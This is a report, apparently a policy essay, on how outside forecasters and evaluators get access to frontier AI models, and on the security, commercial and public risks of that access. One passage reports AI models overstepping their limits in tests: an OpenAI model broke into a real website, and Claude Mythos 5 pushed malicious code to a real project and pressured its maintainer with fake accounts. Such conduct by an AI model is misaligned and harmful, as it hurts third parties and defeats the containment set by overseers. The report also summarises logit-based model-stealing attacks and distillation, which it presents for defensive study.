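A fair test would start with questions that have clear answers on known dates, such as the next model's AECI score or its time horizon. Organisers would randomly assign forecasters of similar skill to three groups. The first would use only public evidence, the second would also get a short table of loss and compute figures, and the third would get internal records and interviews.

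All three groups would need the same amount of time. METR's investigation took about 27 person-weeks, and that much work might improve a forecast even without access to private documents. An independent body would keep the forecasts sealed until the answers became public, so that the participants would not reveal the developer's plans.

For each question, the organisers could measure the benefit of private evidence as

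gain = ln(p_private) − ln(p_public),

where each p is the probability that a group gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose that the public group gives an event a 50% chance and the private group gives it 70%. The private group gains 0.34 if the event happens and loses 0.51 if it does not. Private evidence that merely made people more confident would therefore lower their average score.

If the average gain were one third of its standard deviation, the test would need about 70 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Questions about one company in one quarter are far from independent, because a single successful model can change all the answers. The organisers would therefore need questions covering several developers and probably several years.

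In a smaller version, each forecaster would record a prediction from public evidence, read the private records, and then predict again. This controls for differences in skill between forecasters, but the second prediction also benefits from extra time to think. A comparison group given only the extra time would show how much it helped.

Members of METR's team disagreed about Anthropic's acceleration, so two teams should analyse the same private evidence separately. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

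METR tentatively plans to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. It could begin the smaller test then by having its staff write down their forecasts before opening the companies' files.

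## Who gets access today, and under what rules?

METR could study Anthropic's internal records only because Anthropic agreed. No current American or European AI law entitles a forecaster to see an unreleased model or a developer's compute logs. An outsider who wants more than a customer's access can apply to a research programme, become one of a developer's chosen evaluators, join a government institute, or instead study a model that anyone can download.

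### Research credits and open-weight models

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which last a year and work on any of its public models. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the program to non-profits that do research and people with an active affiliation to a university or other research organisation. These rules probably allow Epoch AI to apply but exclude a forecaster who works alone.

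The credits make research cheaper but give no access beyond what paying customers have. OpenAI's usage policies still apply, and the credits don't cover helpful-only or unreleased models. They also buy little testing. Running METR's 228 tasks six to eight times each takes about 1,400 to 1,800 attempts, so $1,000 would allow 55 to 73 cents per attempt. A single attempt at a long task can use millions of tokens.

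Anthropic has offered free credits for research on AI safety and alignment, and Google has offered academics credits and higher usage limits for its Gemini models. OpenAI also opened applications for a second programme on 23 November 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* restricts it to faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have recently published in computer science, mathematics, engineering or the natural sciences, so an economist who forecasts the effects of AI would not obviously qualify. The programme helps academics use ChatGPT in their own research but does not give them access to study the model itself.

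Open-weight models give everyone white-box access, and nobody can withdraw it later. Researchers can fine-tune them, read every activation and calculate their loss on any text, which is why most of the experiments on hidden capabilities and loss used them. But they trail the best closed models. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on its capabilities index.

That lag comes on top of the delay before a closed model's release. If open models trail public closed models by three months, and those trail internal ones by another three, a researcher with open weights is six months behind the frontier. On the trend of doubling every 3.5 months, the time horizon grows about 3.3-fold in six months. Most open models also come from other developers, so they may respond to fine-tuning or extra compute differently from Claude or GPT.

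### Evaluators under contract

Developers give much deeper access to a few private evaluators that they choose. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside evaluators test skills such as hacking, laboratory planning and completing long tasks autonomously, and gave them secure access to early checkpoints.

In exchange, evaluators accept limits on what they can publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that evaluators could freely publish tests they ran independently on a released model. It said that pre-release results fell under a non-disclosure agreement or needed its approval, and that it had the final say over what went into its own system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These terms hinder forecasters most when a pre-release result is surprising, because early publication would be most informative then.

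OpenAI has since made its terms more formal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. The principles include time for OpenAI to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover secure on-site work, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and the timing of publication.

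Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right would be valuable in a forecasting contract too, because readers could judge how much a conclusion depends on records the evaluator never saw. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal alignment tests.

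OpenAI's pilot offers less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators access like that of employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI is running it voluntarily and the four partners are credible.

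Even employee-level access would help forecasters only if someone used it to study the pace of progress. OpenAI's announcement is about alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo's staff may see capabilities grow as they follow models through training, but their task is not to measure that growth.

New evaluators may join the established ones. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies. Businesses such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already test AI systems for clients. But changing evaluators could easily interrupt the long series of results that forecasters need.

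### Government institutes

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, also test models before release. They rely on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to sign one.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements cover testing before and after release, and that developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Few private researchers can get such models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

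An executive order followed on 2 June, telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with the developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). In August the White House said it would not publish the framework and that only the companies invited to take part would know the details (Forlini, 2026). A forecaster therefore cannot learn from it which capabilities the government tests for or what result would cause concern.

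Independent forecasters benefit from government access when the institutes publish their findings. The UK institute did so in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on tests of more than 30 models since 2023. Regular reports like this would be useful even if they didn't name the models, as long as they gave the date of each test and reused some tasks.

### Protection for uninvited researchers

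Researchers without a contract can test public models, but some of the most useful tests look like misuse. A researcher testing whether a model can help build a weapon may try to get around its refusals, and the developer may respond by closing the account or threatening to sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts.

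The second promise is harder to keep, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher and their requests may look identical to a real researcher's. The proposal would have trusted third parties, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, and would give anyone suspended a fair appeal. Vetting would still exclude some people, but the company being studied would not choose which researchers can study it.

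OpenAI responded to an early draft of "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" by extending its legal protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. It has done less to protect researchers' accounts. Through its research programme, it tells safety researchers to appeal if they think a warning or suspension was a mistake, so suspended researchers stay locked out in the meantime.

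In cybersecurity, outside organisations can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A participant in the discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay on access for outside safety groups, knew of no similar programme for the safeguards that restrict help with AI research. The lack of one would affect forecasters directly, because they especially want to know how well AI can do AI research. A METR employee wrote that it would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure Anthropic's Fable model if the model's safeguards always applied to METR.

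Forecasters who test ordinary programming or mathematics rarely need a safe harbour, because their tests break no rules. Forecasters who test other capabilities could be banned, which would leave a gap in their series of measurements that they could not fill once the developer had retired the model.

### What the laws and the White House accord require

The table draws mainly on a summary of the laws by METR (2026).

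| Rules | Start | Access for outside assessors | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Adequate access to the model, information, resources and time | Summary of the model report, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | None required | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required | Much like California's, with a more detailed framework |
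| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary | Much like California's, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | External auditor assesses whether safety controls work | Not among its four steps |

The EU Code gives evaluators the most access. It explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, whose strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers that sign the Code should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months after that for their most capable ones. They can skip this for a new model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. Meta has not signed, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

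Under the Code, adequate access may include activations, logits, reasoning traces and a version with minimal safeguards, if this is compatible with security. The Code recommends at least 20 business days before release. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels because the Code doesn't define "appropriate" access precisely, and developers still have a lot of room to decide what access to give.

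An organisation that both evaluates and forecasts could learn a lot during those 20 days. Other forecasters would learn much less, because the full report goes to the EU's AI Office. Tests every six months would track progress only fairly coarsely, since the time horizon could more than triple between them. The Code covers only four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. A developer could comply fully without measuring general progress in programming or science.

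California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but they do not have to publish these summaries. Developers must also report serious safety incidents. Forecasters cannot get those reports through a records request, because they are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

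The reports that developers must publish with new models are more useful. They summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. In principle, they could provide a dated set of capability scores for every major release. But the developer chooses the tests under its own framework and can replace them as they saturate, so the scores may not be comparable from one release to the next.

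Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of large frontier developers. To protect auditors' independence, the law bars them from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid based on what they find. Developers must give auditors the material they need, but can insist on confidentiality and on-site reviews. Developers then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit.

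Even so, forecasters will learn little from the audits. Auditors will check whether the developer wrote a safety framework, followed it and published the required reports. The law doesn't require them to assess whether the models are safe or how quickly they are improving. Forecasters will mainly gain better evidence that a company carried out the assessments it described.

The White House accord is broader but has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four steps:

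1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord's first step commits companies to measure what forecasters want to know, including the capabilities of models still in training. But the results go to auditors and directors, so forecasters would gain nothing from the accord unless it added some form of publication.

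The White House announced no way to enforce its safety accord with major AI developers (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord may already have had some effect, since OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as a way of keeping its commitments under it.

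### Should outsiders get the same models as insiders?

*Model access for third-parties* argues that the gap between insiders and outsiders is likely to grow, and that closing it should be a top priority for the outside safety community. It lists five causes, starting with the most serious:

- developers never release their best models;
- they release them months after staff start using them;
- they add safeguards that block legitimate work;
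- they charge too much or limit use;
- they don't let outsiders fine-tune the models.

The essay is mainly about outsiders who want AI to do research for them. It argues that if AI progress keeps accelerating, a fixed delay will put them further and further behind. It illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures Project's model of how much AI speeds up software research.

| Date in the scenario | Speed-up for insiders | For outsiders three months behind | For outsiders six months behind |
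|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a six-month delay, the insiders' advantage grows from about 1.9-fold to 25-fold and then 190-fold in less than a year. According to the essay, the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders would concentrate on work that AI speeds up less than software research. The figures also depend on explosive acceleration, which forecasters still dispute. If progress were steady, the same delay would keep outsiders behind by a constant factor.

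In June, the essay called it plausible (perhaps 10% likely) that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy access to. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so that has not happened. Delay is still a problem, as OpenAI's loss figures included a model it had not released.

Developers do have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat those filters, and could misuse that knowledge or have it stolen. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can disrupt a release schedule.

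Outside tests can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI describes a third-party hacking test in which a setup mistake connected its models to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

A reply to the essay argues that these risks are manageable. If there are only a fifth as many outsiders with access as employees with access, the outsiders need not add much risk. As AI companies grow, they will also want interfaces that are safe even when an employee is untrustworthy, and they could cheaply offer those interfaces to outsiders. This is a reasonable argument for letting outsiders fine-tune models through an API, but it doesn't cover compute records or training methods, which a competitor could exploit as soon as someone passed them on.

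Forecasters probably need equal access less than most of the groups on the essay's list. A safety researcher who wants AI to run experiments needs to use the model, so another group's access can't replace their own. Forecasters mostly need the results, so one trusted tester with early access could serve the whole field by publishing dated scores.

METR is the closest to filling that role. The essay lists METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project as trackers and forecasters who might get better access. Of the three, only METR is among the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named for their embedded programmes. Epoch AI builds its index and chip estimates largely from public information. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts using METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

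METR may have access that other forecasters don't know about. A METR employee said in the discussion that it had not described its access publicly, except for models whose evaluations it had already published. One participant defended this silence, arguing that an evaluator known to have special access would attract hackers and prompt other groups to demand the same access from developers. Others were unconvinced, at least about keeping secret whether METR could use a released model with its restrictions on AI research removed.

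## What could leak, and how can the risk be contained?

Special access can attract hackers. In early May 2026, METR received a tip that attackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get into frontier models. According to METR (2026), the attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly put some outputs from private models in a database that a skilled outsider could have reached. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never noticed it.

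The damage from a leak depends on what gets out. A thief who has a model's weights can run it indefinitely, which is more damaging than a rival learning how much compute went into it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) compared these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating means it helps considerably, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows some of their ratings.

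| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, including logits and reasoning traces | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Internals, read-only | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Internals, with the power to change them | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data and methods | Not rated | High | Low | High |
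| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are experts' judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Companies have disclosed too few incidents to check the ratings against. Google supported the project and has an interest in how strict access rules become.

The table has no row for loss figures or compute totals. The closest row is training data and methods, which scores high for know-how because it includes data pipelines and training techniques. Someone could learn how to train a model from those, but not from a single loss figure.

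### Theft of the weights

Weight theft is the hardest leak to repair. The thief can remove the safety training, run the model without filters and pass on copies, and the developer can't revoke anyone's access.

Meta's LLaMA is the best-known case of a leak. In February 2023, Meta sent the model, including its weights, to outside researchers it had approved. Soon anyone could download the whole model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors made worse by weak protection. Meta had no control over the files once it had sent them.

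*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights. It defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people access them, and harden the interfaces through which people and software use the model.

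Evaluators normally work through an interface that lets them send prompts, fine-tune the model or read its activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. To take the weights, an attacker who stole an evaluator's login would still have to break out of the interface and then move a very large file past the developer's monitoring.

Model weights are easier to protect because they take up so much space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,800 attempts at METR's tasks and each produces a million tokens of about four bytes. The text would total 7.2 gigabytes, so the weights are about 140 times larger. A developer could therefore cap the data leaving its servers at several times what the test needs, which would stop anyone from copying out the weights without interfering with the evaluator's work. The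 cap only works if it covers every route out, including the ones staff use.

Forecasters have little reason to ask for copies of the weights, because they can run their tests, fine-tuning and loss measurements on the developer's machines.

### What token probabilities reveal about a model's design

In 2024, two research teams showed that an API that returns token probabilities also gives away part of the model's design. The reason lies in the last step of the calculation. The model has a list of d internal numbers, h, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

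logits = W × h.

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens or more, but the model's width, d, is usually only several thousand, so every full set of logits is a mixture of the same d patterns. If someone collects full sets for many different prompts, the first d will be linearly independent, and every later set will be a combination of them. They can find the model's width by counting the independent sets.

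In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues used this to recover essentially the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated that width at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to Carlini's team. OpenAI, for instance, stopped customers from seeing how adjusting a token's logit changes the reported probabilities.

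Charnock and colleagues cite this work as a reason for caution about grey-box access, but the leak was small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, the final layer holds about 410 million weights, and nobody can run a model with only its last layer. The width does hint at the model's size, since an ordinary language model has roughly

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width².

Assuming 32 layers, which is common in open models of that width, the formula gives about 6.4 billion parameters. But the layer count is a guess, and the formula fails for mixture-of-experts models. Both a rival and a forecaster would learn a little from the estimate.

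Finlayson and colleagues also found that a model's full outputs work as a fingerprint, so outsiders can use the leak to tell when a provider has changed the model behind an API without saying so. They suggested that providers might see this as a feature. It would help forecasters who repeat the same test for months, because they could otherwise mistake an unannounced change for a trend.

Developers can give forecasters most of what they need without revealing the model's width. To predict multiple-choice scores, a forecaster needs the probabilities of only the four or five answer options, rather than of 100,000 tokens. Users cannot work out a width of several thousand from so few numbers per prompt, as long as the interface stops them from repeating the prompt with other options until they have the probability of every token.

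### Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A rival can also copy what a model does without learning how it works inside, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in its 2025 paper on R1 that it had fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming, though they fell short of R1.

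The same year, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated querying to distil OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI was alleging misuse of its API rather than a break-in. Reasoning traces make distillation more effective because they show the working as well as the answer, which is one reason developers hide them from ordinary customers.

An honest evaluator is unlikely to train a rival model, so the bigger danger is a stolen key. A thief stole one from METR in March 2026, separately from the May attacks. A researcher had put the key in an app on a personal server, and the app's login check failed silently. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 of credits. At $10 per million tokens, that would pay for 60 billion tokens, or 800,000 examples of 75,000 tokens each.

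The key worked only for public models, so no secrets leaked. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and routinely cause strange errors, and because the developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill. At the time, METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key. It has since added spending alerts where it can. A hard limit set by the developer would be an easy safeguard, since an evaluator can estimate a test's usage in advance.

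Hurel and colleagues recommend watermarked outputs, reviews of query patterns, and contracts that forbid evaluators to log outputs for distillation and require them to destroy data. Destroying data hurts forecasting, because evaluators reread old transcripts to find cheating and faulty tasks, sometimes long after the test, and they cannot correct an old score if they have deleted the evidence. Storing the data securely on the developer's side would be better than deleting it.

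### Dangerous knowledge

Giving evaluators access to helpful-only models and fine-tuning can put the public at risk as well as the developer. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Anything the evaluator learned about defeating the safety filters would also work against the public version.

Criminals misuse models even with the safeguards on. Hurel and colleagues cite Anthropic's August 2025 disclosure that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations. A version of the model that never refuses would have made the attacks easier.

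Fine-tuning adds a danger because the user can teach the model something new. The maker of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023, claimed to have built it by fine-tuning an open model on data about malware. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the training examples and keep the altered model in an isolated environment. But the developer may have trouble telling an attack from a legitimate test, because an evaluator testing for a hidden hacking skill also has to train the model on correct examples of hacking.

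Loss and compute figures carry almost none of this risk. A helpful-only model carries much more, because it can answer any number of new questions, including ones its developer never thought of. Test results fall in between. The share of hacking tasks a model solved is fairly safe to publish, but the transcripts may contain working attacks.

It is therefore striking how METR ranks the information it holds, from least to most sensitive:

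1. Material it has published.
2. Unpublished results and keys for public models.
3. Outputs from private models, hidden reasoning traces, and keys to private models or models without their usual safeguards.
4. Highly sensitive company information, such as architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

The fourth group covers much of what forecasters want, presumably including unpublished loss curves and compute records. METR ranks it as more sensitive than access to a model without safeguards, though it keeps both behind information barriers. That ranking makes sense for an organisation that must keep developers' trust, but it reflects harm to the companies more than harm to the public, for whom the third group is more dangerous.

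For most forecasts, the simplest protection is to avoid using dangerous versions of a model, such as the helpful-only model. Forecasters of programming or mathematical ability rarely need them. For hacking and biology, a vetted tester can run the helpful-only model and publish dated scores without the transcripts.

### Harm from the tests themselves

A test can also do damage directly if the model acts on the real world. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted.

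The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Telling a model to leave real people alone is evidently a weak safeguard. OpenAI had a similar accident, in which a model broke into a real website, so competent testers have now failed to contain a test at least twice.

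METR reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary capability tests, most of which give the model no reason to attack anything.

The RUSI framework offers little help here. Hurel and colleagues list model misbehaviour as one of three sources of risk but concentrate on harm that people cause, deliberately or by mistake. Their paper came out in May, two months before the institute's test. A revised version should cover models that act outside the test, because evaluators increasingly test agents with real tools.

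The obvious remedy is to disconnect the model from the internet and give it imitation websites and accounts. This makes the test less realistic, and a model may behave differently if it notices that they are fake. This problem matters less to forecasters than to safety auditors. Most tasks used to estimate a time horizon have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so testers can usually supply the necessary files in advance.

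### Commercial secrets

According to 机器之心, loss curves have long been the frontier companies' most sensitive research secret, because they reflect the quality of a company's data, model designs and algorithms. They also reveal its plans. For example, Anthropic's curve included three models it had not released, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, so competitors now know roughly what to expect from Anthropic's next release.

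A competitor can also learn from the shape of the curve. A company that has given up on improving pretraining might try again after seeing a rival's loss fall steeply. It would know that a large improvement was possible, but not how to achieve it.

Loss and compute together reveal much more. Suppose company A reaches a certain loss with 5 × 10^25 operations and company B needs 5 × 10^26 to reach the same loss on the same text. B then knows that A's methods are ten times as efficient. B can work out how much computing power it would save by catching up, and use that to decide how much to spend on research or on hiring A's staff.

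This comparison depends on a shared test text. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, so nobody else can run their models on it, and it did not publish the training compute with the results. Both choices limit what rivals can learn. A shared dataset would let forecasters compare companies' losses, but it would also let competitors compare them.

Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "took some consideration" but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the competitive harm. Mowshowitz agrees that the harm to OpenAI was real. The decision still looks sound, because rivals could already test most of the 13 models, which were public, and the figures contain no methods. Forecasters also learned from them about a change in pretraining that public benchmarks had not shown.

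OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to publish its own curve 12 days later. Kaplan noted that companies rarely share this kind of data and said he was "responding in kind". If every developer publishes, each gives up a secret but learns the others'. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since the figures showed its pretraining improving quickly, which could help it with customers and investors.

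Anthropic had been more cautious in November, when it redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted assessment contains loss scores, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic published the same kind of figure in December that it had withheld a month earlier. Developers may sometimes call a number too sensitive to share only because no competitor has shared it yet.

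The safety part of Anthropic's argument is harder to dismiss. If a secret training method leaked, every developer, including those with weaker safeguards, could make more capable models sooner. This is a reason to protect methods and detailed logs, but it applies much less to a curve that shows only the results.

### What the safeguards cost

A research interface is an API that exposes a model's internals but not its weights. Someone has to build and maintain it, and each extra feature can leak information, as the token probabilities did. To reduce the risk, the developer can switch off any features a particular test doesn't need.

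**On-site rooms.** Evaluators can read documents and logs on company computers in a room at the company's offices, though they may still remember what they read. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies in other industries routinely use supervised reading rooms, escorts and staff screening for outside inspectors. Rooms work well for checking compute records and interviewing staff, because the evaluator needs to reach a conclusion rather than take data away. Large experiments are hard to run this way, and a small forecasting group may not be able to spare anyone for weeks.

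**Vetting and logging.** The extra risk from a few vetted outsiders depends on how many insiders already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people leaks it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n.

If 1,000 employees know a secret, the chance of a leak is about 63%, and telling six evaluators raises it by only about a fifth of a percentage point. If 20 employees know it, telling six evaluators raises the chance from 2.0% to 2.6%, an increase of nearly a third. Sharing capability scores that most of the staff can already see should therefore add little risk, while sharing a training method known to one small team requires more care.

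The formula leaves out the evaluator's own computers, which are a new target. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for the technical controls against every risk they list, including stolen credentials, while developers and evaluators share responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual controls. The theft of METR's key shows why evaluators need technical controls of their own. METR's official systems already required secure logins, but the key was on a machine outside those systems.

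Logs help only if someone reads them. Accounts that expire automatically take less work and also end access that would otherwise continue after the contract. Hurel and colleagues treat stolen credentials and lingering access as problems that make every other risk worse.

**Confidentiality inside the evaluator.** METR (2026) reports that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each private model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who evaluate it can generate or read its outputs, using a secret copy of METR's software. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Because access is restricted, fewer colleagues can check the work.

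Some leaks are hard to recognise. METR warns its staff that confirming they *don't* have access to something gives information away, and that forecasting on public prediction markets can too, if they may have inside knowledge of the subject. A forecast can also reveal how strong the private evidence is. If a forecaster known to have read private records moves from 30% to 80%, the odds rise from 3:7 to 4:1, about 9.3 times as high. Readers can infer that the private evidence was about nine times as likely to appear if the event was going to happen as if it was not. Forecasters can make this harder to infer by updating on fixed dates, when public news also affects the number, or by giving one combined forecast for several companies.

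**Privacy-preserving computation.** A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer could load its model into the enclave, a third party could load a secret text, and the enclave would release only the model's loss on that text. The developer would not see the text and so could not train on it, and the third party would not see the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method that lets a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the model.

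Charnock and colleagues think both tools must become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. A single loss measurement seems a good place to start because it needs far less computation than weeks of agent tests and releases only one number.

**Rounded and delayed figures.** Forecasters need loss to two decimal places. Rounding to two places introduces an error of at most 0.005, equal to about 12 days of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Rounding to one would reduce four years of OpenAI's loss figures to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Compute figures can be much rougher. If developers rounded them to the nearest half power of ten (10^25, 3 × 10^25, 10^26), the error would be at most a factor of 1.8, which is smaller than in most outside estimates for closed models.

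However, rounding hides little from competitors, because they also mainly want the broad picture. Delay protects a developer better, since a figure about a model loses most of its commercial value once rivals can buy access to the model. A fixed delay doesn't distort the measured rate of progress, though it gives forecasters less warning. Outsiders began to see the change that started in February 2026 in November of that year. If OpenAI had published every loss figure six months late, they would have begun to see it in August.

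Security costs are hardest on small organisations. After its two incidents, METR hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from outside consultants. A forecaster who works alone could not do this, so they should not hold a key to an unreleased model, but they can safely use published figures.

The table sets the main risk of each kind of access beside its value for forecasting and the safeguard that fits it best.

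| Access | Forecasting value | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Trends in released models | Copying through outputs; stolen keys | Spending limits and checks on query patterns |
| Reasoning traces | Show cheating, refusals and faulty tests | Easier copying | Vetted users; secure storage of transcripts |
| Helpful-only model | Better estimates of dangerous skills | Help with serious crimes | One vetted tester; publish scores without transcripts |
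| Fine-tuning | Reveals hidden skills | Removal of safety training; new harmful skills | Isolated API; checks on training examples |
| Token probabilities | Show progress before scores rise | Clues to the model's design | Return only the listed answers |
| Checkpoints | Months of extra warning | Early view of a product; immature safeguards | Tests on the developer's servers; codenames |
| Agent tests with real tools | Closest to real work | Harm to outsiders | No live internet; imitation targets |
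| Activations and gradients | Little for most forecasts | Theft of design details; ways round safeguards | Research interface that keeps the weights inside |
| Copy of the weights | Little beyond hosted access | Permanent loss of control | Don't hand them over |
| Loss figures | Early sign of change in pretraining | Rivals learn the pace and what is possible | Two decimal places; a fixed delay if necessary |
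| Compute records | Separate bigger runs from better methods | Rivals learn how efficient the methods are | Rounded totals in public; full logs on site |
| Work inside the company | Causes of progress; unreleased models | Leaks of methods and plans | On-site rooms, vetting and expiring accounts |

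## Can forecasts built on private evidence be trusted?

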